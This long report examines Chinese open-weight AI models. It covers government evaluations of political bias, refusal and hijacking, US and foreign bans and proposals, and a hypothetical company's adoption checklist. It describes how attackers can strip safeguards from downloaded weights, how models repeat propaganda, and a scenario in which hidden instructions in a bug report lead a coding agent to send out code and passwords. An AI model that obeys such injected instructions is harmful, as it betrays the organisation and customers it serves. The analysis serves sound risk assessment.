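Refusal scores also reveal little about what a determined attacker can do, because CAISI tested the models with their trained-in safeguards in place, and an attacker can remove them. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. A model's hacking ability is a better guide to the threat from such attackers than its refusal score.

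The scores are still useful to an organisation that offers the model to the public, because most of its users can't alter the weights. A school with a homework chatbot needs either a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests or a filter that blocks them. But fewer refusals can help security defenders, as Hugging Face found after its breach.

### Political answers

CAISI tests a model for political bias by asking it questions on sensitive subjects and comparing each answer with a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points for that question. If the list has four points and the answer agrees with one, the score for that question is 25 per cent. The model's overall score is the average across all the questions.

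In the September 2025 evaluation, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the news site iHLS.

The gap was smaller for one of DeepSeek's models in English. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The English rate is about twice the American one, but if each model answered 190 questions once, that would be nine or ten answers against about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The larger gap in Chinese is much less likely to be.

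The American models also scored above zero, so a low score doesn't prove political training. A model may agree with a talking point because its training data included a newspaper article making the same claim, or the grader may make a mistake. A model's score is therefore useful mainly in comparison with other models' scores.

Kimi K2 Thinking showed an even larger difference between languages. CAISI reported in December 2025 that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and that it was censored very little in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's earlier scores.

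A London company that tests Kimi K2 Thinking only in English could easily miss the problem and then offer the model to Chinese-speaking customers. Four languages are also a small sample. Research funded by the Swedish government suggests that the pattern varies by model.

### Products built on Chinese models

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for *Guided Intelligence*, a study by the research group China Media Project (Colville, Yang and colleagues). The researchers tested models from ten companies, including products that other developers had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of what they call information guidance, the Chinese Communist Party's practice of steering public opinion.

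They distinguish between hard and soft propaganda. Hard propaganda includes refusals and answers that read like government statements. Soft propaganda plays down criticism and emphasises positive or official messages, so an answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

Alibaba's Qwen3 produced hard propaganda mostly in English. It aggressively defended the Chinese government's actions in Xinjiang when researchers asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when they asked in Thai and Hindi. CAISI's Kimi result might have led someone to expect the reverse. The older Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages but followed the party line on human rights in Tibet, so a buyer who tested it only on Tiananmen would have thought it was nearly unbiased.

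Further training by another company doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Abeja, a listed Japanese company with government grants to develop AI, built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model eventually answered in Chinese. It briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer, it described itself as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support China's official position.

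Small changes in wording also affected the answers Abeja's model gave. When the researchers used only the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the model acknowledged Japan's control of them. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it claimed that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times.

NurAI, a Malaysian assistant designed for Muslim users, runs on DeepSeek's V3. It gave balanced answers to some questions in English, but its answers became more like DeepSeek's when the researchers wrote in Chinese or made typing errors in certain sensitive questions. This is probably because the later training covered ordinary questions in the product's main languages but not unusual inputs. The same could happen to any company that fine-tunes a Chinese model on a few thousand tidy examples.

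The researchers also compared two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking. The downloadable version, which they ran without internet access, closely followed official narratives on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. Moonshot's own chatbot, which can search the web, gave balanced answers on some of these subjects and cited foreign sources. On others, it began an answer, stopped and displayed a refusal. Self-hosting avoids Moonshot's filter but also removes the web search that had improved some answers. An adopter could connect its own search tool, and the answers would depend on the sources that tool used.

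The findings on Kimi and CAISI's low English score could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose a model repeats 70 per cent of the talking points on ten questions out of 100 and none on the rest. Its average is 7 per cent, but anyone who asks about those ten subjects will get something close to a government statement. Soft propaganda might not affect CAISI's score at all. For example, every time the researchers asked about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, Kimi's chatbot recommended a Xinjiang study tour run by two universities, one of which has worked with the Xinjiang authorities on their international messaging. A list of talking points would probably not include a recommendation like that.

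*Guided Intelligence* is better at showing what kinds of bias exist than how common they are. Colville and colleagues describe it as a qualitative study and normally asked each question three times. If a biased answer didn't appear in three attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 63 per cent. "None completely free" is also a strict standard, because a model fails it by giving one slanted answer.

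### Estonia's findings on DeepSeek

Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* (2026) that DeepSeek conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda when it discusses Estonia's security. The think tank CEPA groups this finding with the Swedish-funded study and an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome, and concludes that content controls in leading Chinese models extend well beyond China's domestic politics.

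This matters for governments, news organisations and schools outside China, which might not expect a question about the Baltic states to be politically sensitive. CAISI's questions on Chinese history and politics would not reveal this problem. But the headline finding doesn't include a rate, so it can't show whether DeepSeek is worse on Estonia than on other subjects.

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service also warns that every question users ask DeepSeek helps train Chinese AI. That warning can apply to DeepSeek's own app, but not to weights running on an isolated server. The bias can be in the weights themselves, and isolating the server does not remove it.

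Political bias will have little effect on many businesses, since a model that sorts invoices, for example, rarely has to discuss Xinjiang. Testing for it matters most in models that summarise news, teach students or answer questions from the public, though CrowdStrike's results suggest that political training might also affect code.

### How fair the comparisons are

The refusal tests compare different kinds of product. CAISI tested the public versions of the American models with their outer filters on, but tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without filters, because a self-hosted copy has none unless the user adds them.

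This is a reasonable way to compare what customers get, but it can't show which company trained its model better. Suppose two models each comply with 40 per cent of harmful requests, and one has a filter that stops four-fifths of the harmful answers. The filtered model will score 8 per cent and the other 40 per cent, although the weights are equally safe. An adopter could close the gap by adding a similar filter to the second model.

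Filters are less likely to account for all of the 2025 result, because a filter would have to stop more than nine out of ten harmful answers to bring a rate of 94 per cent down to 8. A comparison with gpt-oss alone would help settle the question, since its weights are public too, but NIST's summary combines the American models into one figure.

Small samples are another limitation. With 30 requests, each answer changes the score by more than three points. A model that complied with three of the 30 would score 10 per cent, but its true rate could be from about 2 to 27 per cent. Similarly, a model that refuses a quarter of exploit tasks could still refuse none in a set of ten. Chance is unlikely to explain large differences, such as 94 per cent against 8, but it could explain small differences between two models.

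The software around a model can also greatly change its score. Japan's AI Safety Institute gave GLM-5.3 the 41 ExploitBench tasks in October 2026, and the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In 32 of the tasks, it never used the tool that scores an attempt. The institute changed three settings, mostly to do with how the software handled the model's earlier reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34.

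That test measured hacking ability, but the same kind of error could make a model look safe in a hijacking test, because an agent that can't use its tools properly won't carry out an attacker's instructions either. CAISI reduced this risk for GLM-5.2 by using Z.ai's recommended settings and reproducing two of its published scores, though both scores were for answering questions rather than working as an agent.

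Outsiders can't repeat most of CAISI's security tests, because the hijacking scenarios, hacking requests and biology questions are private. CAISI has good reasons to keep them private, since developers could train on published questions and a list of sensitive biology questions might be dangerous. But readers have to trust CAISI's grading, and the political setting makes that harder. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the DeepSeek report as a contest between American AI and "adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

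The report doesn't support such a broad conclusion. CAISI found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, but it tested no models from foreign countries other than China. Some of the questions came from the administration's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI. CAISI's political test measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. A ministry in Brazil might also want to know how often American models repeat official American positions, which the test doesn't measure.

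CAISI's later reports give some reason to trust the measurements, because they include results that testers who only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would probably have left out. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, for example, doesn't suit Lutnick's argument. Nor does a later finding on cost. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but seven months later, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

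### What remains untested

CAISI's reports don't all cover the same risks, so a newer report doesn't always replace an older one.

| Model and date of report | Hijacking | Harmful requests | Political answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
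| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI), July 2026 | No | Exploit-building and network attacks only | No |

The political results are the most out of date. The newest result in the table is for a model from November 2025, and Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The security tests for GLM-5.2 did include DeepSeek V4, which GLM-5.2 outperformed along with other models.

A November 2026 report from the US House Homeland Security Committee found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is also true of American models. The finding is a reason to test more widely, but it is not evidence about any particular model.

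More results may come from Europe. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that in October EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure.

No government appears to have published a security or political test of a Xiaomi or Meituan model, and NIST's list of CAISI publications up to December 2026 includes none. Hijacking results vary too much between developers to predict how these models would perform. Political bias is more predictable, since Chinese content rules also cover Xiaomi and Meituan. But Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking differed in which languages brought out the bias, so only testing can show which languages would do so in Xiaomi's MiMo or Meituan's LongCat.

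## Government advice, bans and pressure

No US law stops an ordinary private company from downloading and running a Chinese open-weight model. The Pentagon and its contractors can't use DeepSeek's models, and a Senate bill would extend the ban to Xiaomi's. No government appears to have published a security test of Xiaomi's models. The other American measures so far are advice, bills that have not passed, and plans that officials have described to reporters. Other governments that have acted against DeepSeek have mostly targeted its app rather than its weights.

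### What each measure can reach

A government can't recall published weights any more than the developer can. It has to act through companies it can find and penalise, such as cloud providers, app stores and its own suppliers.

The table lists the measures roughly from weakest to strongest. The example in the last column is a hypothetical engineering firm that downloaded MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026 and runs it on its own servers.

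| Measure | Who has to obey | What changes for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance on AI security | Nobody | It may test and isolate the model more carefully |
| Warning about a named product | Nobody | Its customers and insurers may ask questions |
| Procurement ban | Government bodies and their suppliers | It has to stop using the model for government work |
| Compulsory disclosure | Whichever companies the rule covers | It keeps the model but has to tell the public |
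| Ban on hosting or dealing | Cloud companies, resellers and sometimes users | Its copy still works, and stays legal unless the ban covers use |

A ban on hosting would affect small companies most, because most of them don't have the hardware to run MiMo themselves and can only use it through a host. A bank with its own machines could keep using it. To stop the bank as well, the government would have to ban use of the model, and enforcing that ban would require finding out what is running on servers that have no contact with outside networks.

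### Advice from the security agencies

In March 2026, security agencies from eight countries published a paper on AI supply chains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work, with the US National Security Agency (NSA) among its partners. According to TechInformed, the paper covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. The agencies tell organisations to quarantine external data until they have tested it, to prefer safe file formats, and to check hashes or signatures. They also recommend keeping a register of verified model versions, testing performance periodically, and getting an AI bill of materials from suppliers.

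The agencies suggest contract terms for outside services such as hosts. A customer can restrict the host's use of customer data for training, ask for that data to stay in a separate part of the cloud, and reserve the right to audit the host.

Nearly all of this advice applies equally to models from Xiaomi and Meta. The exception is the advice to use trusted and transparent sources. One security manager might take that as a reason to avoid Chinese developers, and another as a reason to download only from a developer's official page.

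The US cyber agency CISA was more specific about open-weight models in its July 2026 guide to open-source software. The guide says agencies should first check whether they can see enough of how the developer built the model, including the training data and process. If they can't, CISA recommends treating the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and managing its risks more strictly, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*.

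OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b falls into this category along with MiMo, while Ai2's fully open OLMo models mostly fall outside it. The comparison with proprietary software may be slightly too favorable to these models, because a proprietary product usually comes with a supplier contracted to fix it, whereas someone who downloads MiMo gets neither the training data nor a contract.

In CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's open-source work, praised CISA's guide and singled out its advice on the risks of putting unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks. But CISA only encourages civilian agencies to follow the guide. In September, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations.

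Neither document bans a Chinese company's models. In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of distillation, but mainly advise American AI companies on protecting their own models. The advisory doesn't show that an organisation running GLM or Kimi is in danger.

### The Pentagon's ban

The main American ban in force is section 1532 of the defence act for 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025. It names DeepSeek and High Flyer, the hedge fund that backs DeepSeek. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the ban also applies to contractors, and that the Secretary of Defense can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as scientific research. Section 6604 requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1.

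For companies the act doesn't name, section 1532 only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance. Summaries often overstate this by describing the section as a ban on all AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Section 1651 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's defence bill for 2027, would change "consider issuing" to "issue" and add ten companies to the list: Baidu, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. MiniMax appears in the bill as "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax", apparently wording left over from a news article.

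Meituan isn't on the list, and neither is StepFun, which the security agencies accuse of distillation. The compulsory guidance would probably still cover both, because it would apply to AI companies domiciled in China. A contractor using Meituan's LongCat would have 90 days to stop after the Secretary issued the guidance.

The bill also covers derivative models, which it defines as those "derived in whole or in material part" from another model. Fine-tuning, compression, merging and distillation all count. An 8-bit copy of MiMo would be a derivative, no matter who made it. So would Composer 2, which the American company Anysphere built on a version of Kimi for its coding tool, Cursor.

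Distillation makes the definition much broader. Nvidia has published training data for its Nemotron models that was generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models. If that data counts as a "material part" of a Nemotron model, the Pentagon would have to give up one of the leading American alternatives to Chinese models. The bill sets no percentage threshold for a "material part". A contractor also can't determine whether a model meets the definition by examining its weights, since distillation doesn't copy the teacher model's weights.

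A further clause would make anyone who provides a derivative of a Chinese company's model a "covered artificial intelligence company". Read literally, the guidance could apply to all of Anysphere's models, including any it built without Kimi. Congress probably doesn't intend that, and the Pentagon could use waivers to avoid it, but a cautious contractor might drop a supplier rather than wait for a waiver.

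Two neighbouring sections would affect suppliers of all nationalities. Section 1652 would require a contractor whose product uses AI to give the Pentagon a list of each model's origin, lineage, licence and integrity reference, and to be able to supply an updated list within 48 hours. This would help the Pentagon enforce section 1651, but contractors can only report what they know, and many derivative models come with poor records.

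Section 1650 would make suppliers cite the sources behind an AI system's answers and mark any that are foreign propaganda outlets. Suppliers can do this when a system searches the web and quotes what it finds. It is much harder when the answer comes from the weights, because training mixes the influence of billions of documents. A model that learned an official Chinese position from thousands of pages has no single source to cite.

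The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June 2026. Its fate was still undecided in mid-July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks. Congress usually settles the annual defence act in December, after combining the two chambers' versions, and often changes or drops sections in the process.

### Plans that would affect other companies

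In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios reported that the Trump administration was looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. The options included procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List in 2025. The paper describes this as a way to block American access to their technology.

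The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, such as chips, but it doesn't normally stop them from using what the company publishes. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Americans have continued to download its GLM models. CAISI, which is part of the same department, downloaded GLM-5.2 to test it.

The newest proposal is mandatory disclosure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from November 20, reports that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies name the Chinese models they use on their websites. It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

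The plan would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Airbnb said that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through American service providers. If so, Alibaba doesn't receive guests' messages. But a company that sent every message to Alibaba's own service could post the same notice as Airbnb, because a notice that gives only the model's name leaves out what customers most need to know, which is who receives their messages. A better rule would also require companies to name the host and the country where it keeps the data.

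The rule would also have to define "use". Depending on the definition, Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, might have to disclose that it runs a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained". If derivatives count, every company whose programmers write code with Composer 2 might have to disclose it too, including companies that don't know where the model came from.

Members of Congress can apply pressure without a new law. Andrew Garbarino, the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who leads the House's select committee on China, have sent letters to Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash as part of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. These letters don't ban anything, but the companies have to consider how their answers will look in public.

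Bills in Congress range from promoting American models to banning Chinese ones. One of the mildest would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (September 2026). The No Adversarial AI Act would bar Chinese AI from all federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. It would also have the government keep a public list of models from foreign adversaries, which private buyers could consult.

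H.R. 8283 concerns how developers build their models. According to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), the US government would identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract results from American models, then consider blacklisting them or imposing sanctions under emergency powers.

The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, is the most restrictive of these measures. It would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, and downloading weights could count as importing. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 became famous.

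| US measure | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, defence act for 2026 | Keeps DeepSeek out of the Pentagon and its contractors' work for it | Law since December 2025 |
| CISA guide | Advises civilian agencies | Published July 2026 |
| Section 1651, defence bill for 2027 | Adds Xiaomi, nine other companies and derivatives | Sent to the full Senate in June 2026 |
| Disclosure plan | Makes companies name the Chinese models they use | Under discussion in November 2026 |
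| Bill to promote American open models | Also publicises the risks of Chinese models | Advanced in Congress, September 2026 |
| H.R. 8283 | Could lead to sanctions for distillation | Approved in committee, April 2026 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bars Chinese AI from federal agencies | Introduced June 2025 |
| Decoupling Act | Bans imports of Chinese AI technology | Introduced January 2025 |

### The power to ban a product

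The administration may not need a new law to go further. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block transactions that pose an unacceptable risk and involve information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. The order's definition of a transaction includes installing and using a product, so Commerce could in principle act against a company that runs a downloaded copy of MiMo. Commerce has used this power against antivirus software and cars, but apparently never against an AI model.

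In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and stop sending updates at the end of September. Existing customers could legally keep the software. The department didn't need to pursue them, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates on new viruses. A language model needs no updates to keep working, so the same approach would leave existing copies of MiMo as useful as before.

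The January 2025 rule on connected cars covers Chinese and Russian software and hardware that link a car to outside networks, as well as Chinese and Russian software that drives the car. The software ban starts with 2027 model-year cars and the hardware ban with 2030 model-year cars. The Commerce Department can enforce the rule because every new car comes from a manufacturer or importer that must declare that the car complies. The nearest equivalents to these companies for AI models are cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face.

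The car rule has two exceptions that would matter a lot if Commerce copied them for AI. The first covers open-source software, unless a company has modified it for its own product without sharing the result. Weights might not qualify, since the rule requires the complete source code. If they did, a company could run the original Kimi, but Composer 2 would lose the exception unless Anysphere published its version. The second exception covers software written before March 17, 2026 that no Chinese or Russian company has maintained since. A similar exception for AI would let an American company keep an old Qwen model and maintain it itself, but not install Alibaba's next version.

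A ban on weights would also face challenges in court. The emergency powers behind the 2019 order don't let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that limit to block restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights count as informational material.

Sanctions could run into a similar problem. In 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that some of the programs weren't property the Treasury could block, because nobody could change them or stop others from using them. Published weights are similar in that nobody can withdraw them, but the comparison isn't exact because the developer usually still holds any copyright in them. Sanctions would be much easier to apply to payments for a developer's online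 service.

### Xiaomi's earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Xiaomi has already successfully challenged one US government listing. In January 2021, during the last week of Trump's first term, the Pentagon named it a "Communist Chinese military company". The listing would have stopped Americans from investing in Xiaomi, but not from buying its phones.

Xiaomi sued. The Pentagon's evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence, and an award its founder, Lei Jun, had received for helping to build socialism with Chinese characteristics. In March, a federal judge found this evidence inadequate and blocked the investment ban, and in May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

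That outcome shows only that the Pentagon couldn't justify its decision, not that Xiaomi has no military ties. In December 2025, nine Republican members of Congress asked the Pentagon to put Xiaomi and DeepSeek on the successor to that list, according to NTD's *Pentagon Pressed to Add to China Blacklist*. The Pentagon had added no new names when NTD reported this in early 2026.

Section 1651 would be harder for Xiaomi to fight than a listing. A department has to justify its decision in court, but Congress can choose what the government buys with much less explanation. Kaspersky challenged a 2017 law that barred federal agencies from using its products and lost on appeal in 2018. The section on Xiaomi includes no findings about MiMo's security, which Congress isn't required to provide.

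### Apps and weights in other countries

Other governments reacted to DeepSeek within days of its app's success in January 2025. Most of them were worried about personal data going to China.

| Government | Action on the app or online service | Weights on a local machine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Data regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Unaffected |
| South Korea | Regulator had new downloads suspended for about two months | Unaffected |
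| Australia | Banned from federal government devices | Unclear, since the order covers DeepSeek "products" |
| Czech Republic | Banned in state administration | Allowed under conditions |
| India | Finance ministry told staff not to use it on office devices | Government planned to host the model in India |

South Korean regulators found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance without proper consent. DeepSeek changed its practices, and its app returned to app stores in April 2025. The regulators had influence over DeepSeek because it wanted to keep offering its service. They would have had no such influence over someone running the weights offline in Seoul.

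The Czech cybersecurity agency distinguished most clearly between DeepSeek's online services and its open models. Its July 2025 warning covered DeepSeek's apps, website and programming interface, but excluded open-source models that people can fully examine and run without any contact with DeepSeek's servers. A firewall can easily block that contact, but nobody can fully examine a model's behaviour from its weights, so a strict official could still refuse permission.

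In the same week that India's finance ministry warned its staff against using DeepSeek and ChatGPT, the technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. Hosting the model locally protects users' data, but it does not reduce political bias or insecure code in the model's output.

The European Union regulates the models themselves, whatever country they come from. Under its AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Open models are exempt from some other duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The first stage of MiMo's training took an estimated 7.6 × 10²⁴, just under that threshold. A company that only runs MiMo doesn't take on the developer's duties, but one that retrains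 it on a very large scale might.

In October 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration and state planning agency issued guidelines on how government offices should use language models. Offices should use them as assistants and guard against invented answers. Larger authorities should build systems that smaller ones can share, so that each county doesn't have to buy its own. Staff must not enter state secrets into models that aren't cleared to handle them. These rules would be just as sensible for a ministry outside China that used MiMo.

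The Chinese government also requires companies to register chatbots they offer to the public and to follow its content rules, and ChatGPT isn't available in China. China restricts foreign AI services far more tightly than the United States does, though Chinese developers have downloaded and built on Meta's open weights.

### The case for restriction

Concerns about Chinese models usually start with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. A Chinese developer ordered to hand over customers' prompts could hardly refuse, and couldn't warn the customers.

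That is a strong reason not to send confidential material to a service run by Xiaomi or Meituan. It is a weaker reason not to self-host, because the developer then has no prompts to hand over. The government could still order a developer to plant a backdoor before release. Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. He is right, because tests can't rule out a backdoor, but nobody has publicly shown that a developer received such an order.

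The law also covers every Chinese company equally, so it can't explain why the Senate bill names Xiaomi and not Meituan. Other governments can demand secret help from companies too. US intelligence law lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American providers. One important difference is that American companies can challenge orders in independent courts, but a ministry in Brazil might reasonably want to keep its data away from Chinese and American hosts alike.

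A second argument is about dependence. According to Reuters, critics of China in Washington fear that Beijing is using cheap open models to make American companies dependent on them. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model, so companies depend on it less than they would on a foreign online service. But a company that has built its tools and training data around Qwen will find it easier to install the next version than to switch to another model, and Alibaba can decide whether to publish that version. A government may also worry about thousands of companies making the same choice, even if each could afford to switch.

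Propaganda is a better reason for restricting some uses than for a general ban. A state school has good reason to reject a history tutor that gives slanted answers on Taiwan, even a self-hosted one, but that slant matters little to a factory that uses the same weights to read maintenance logs.

Supporters of sanctions also argue that companies shouldn't profit from copying American models. This argument is unrelated to whether a model is safe to run, and it depends on accusations that the US government and Anthropic have only partly documented. It would be a poor reason to restrict a developer that nobody has accused, such as Meituan.

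### The case against restriction

Restricting models like DeepSeek's would cost American companies money. At the costs per task that the British AISI measured, a company with 100,000 tasks a year would pay $1.25 million for the closed model Opus 4.5 and $28,000 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. This comparison applies only to tasks that both models can do, and an American open-weight model might cost about as little as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model saves the most where no American open-weight model is good enough.

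Besides raising expenses, a ban on Chinese models could leave security teams without help when American models refuse their requests. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, during its 2026 breach because American models refused to help. An aide to the House investigation told CNBC, as quoted by Slashdot, that the committees want to make sure American companies and defenders don't have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. That is partly an argument for better American open models, which would reduce the use of Chinese ones without a ban.

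Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to CNBC, said it is "ultimately impossible to ban China's open-source AI models". This is plainly true for individuals and criminals, but a law can change what companies do without catching everyone. Most businesses pay for software they could copy illegally, because they have auditors, contracts and employees who might report them. A ban would probably work fairly well on banks and defence suppliers, but hardly at all on the attackers who worry governments most.

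A ban could also make security worse by encouraging people to hide where models come from. If suppliers lost government contracts for labeling a product "based on Kimi", some would leave that off the label. Their customers would then have no way of knowing that a newly discovered flaw in Kimi affected them. Disclosure to a customer, as in section 1652, avoids some of this problem if an honest answer doesn't automatically end the contract.

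Opponents of bans also point out that an organisation can inspect and isolate a downloaded Chinese model, but not a closed American one. But CISA recognises in its advice that inspection has limits, and most companies don't have the staff to do it well.

These arguments strongly support keeping Chinese-hosted services away from official data, whether or not anyone finds a backdoor. They also give a government good reason to keep models it can't verify, including models from friendly countries, out of weapons, power grids and agents with access to sensitive systems. They give little reason to stop a private company from running MiMo offline to sort its invoices, because a ban would deprive the company of a cheap tool without taking any tools away from attackers.

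## How an organisation can assess a model before using it

The same open-weight model can be a good choice for one job and a bad one for another, so an organisation has to assess each use separately. The table lists the quickest checks first, so that an organisation can rule out a model that a contract forbids before spending a month testing it.

| Step | Result that should stop adoption |
|---|---|
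| 1. Define the task and the model's permissions | Nobody can describe the worst likely mistake, or the organisation couldn't accept it |
| 2. Choose the way of use | The data would go to a company that shouldn't have it, or a private set-up costs more than the work is worth |
| 3. Check the licence and the law | A licence term, a customer's contract or a law forbids the use |
| 4. Verify provenance | The files don't match the developer's, or they need code that nobody has read |
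| 5. Test the model on the organisation's own tasks | It makes too many mistakes, or a simpler tool does as well |
| 6. Limit what the model can reach | The job requires access that would let one bad action do serious harm |
| 7. Monitor it | Nobody has time to check the output and respond to alerts |
| 8. Plan a replacement | Essential work would stop if the model became unusable |

Norbeck Pumps, a hypothetical American company with sales of $80 million a year, is considering using MiMo-V2.6-Pro to sort 400,000 old service reports by type of fault and to act as a coding agent for the software that controls its pumps.

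To sort a report, the model reads about eight pages and returns a category. It can't send or delete anything, so the worst likely mistake is putting a report in the wrong folder.

The coding agent would read Norbeck's private code and customers' bug reports, run commands and propose changes. Anyone can send in a bug report with instructions hidden in it. If the agent follows them, it could send Norbeck's code and passwords to a stranger or introduce a flaw into a pump at a chemical plant.

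### What each way of use costs

Each service report takes about 5,000 tokens of input and 750 of output, including the model's reasoning, so 400,000 reports take about two billion input tokens and 300 million output tokens. Franzen gives Xiaomi's prices as $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens. At those prices, the job would cost $870 + $261 = $1,131 on Xiaomi's service, or less than a third of a cent per report.

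| Model and seller | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of sorting the reports |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash from Featherless, a host | $0.063 / $0.20 | $186 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash from Xiaomi | $0.14 / $0.28 | $364 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi | $0.435 / $0.87 | $1,131 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot | $2 / $10 | $7,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | $2 / $10 | $7,000 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro from PrimaLabs, a host | $4 / $8 | $10,400 |
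| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $4 / $20 | $14,000 |

The October prices for Kimi, GPT and Claude come from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). ModelIndex, a price-tracking site, lists the hosts' prices in *PrimaLabs API Pricing* (November 5) and *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (December 4). The totals are approximate because models divide text into tokens differently and some reason at greater length than others.

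Comparing hosts can save money, since PrimaLabs charges more than nine times as much as Xiaomi for the same model. But a low price can also mean a worse product. One of the cheaper hosts for MiMo-V2.6-Flash runs a 4-bit version that accepts only 66,000 tokens at a time, while Xiaomi's accepts about a million. A limit of 66,000 tokens is plenty for a service report but may be too small for long coding tasks, as the average attempt in MiMo-V2.6-Pro's coding-heavy reinforcement learning ran to at least 110,000. Another host was available only 92.4 per cent of the time, a rate that would mean about 55 hours of downtime a month.

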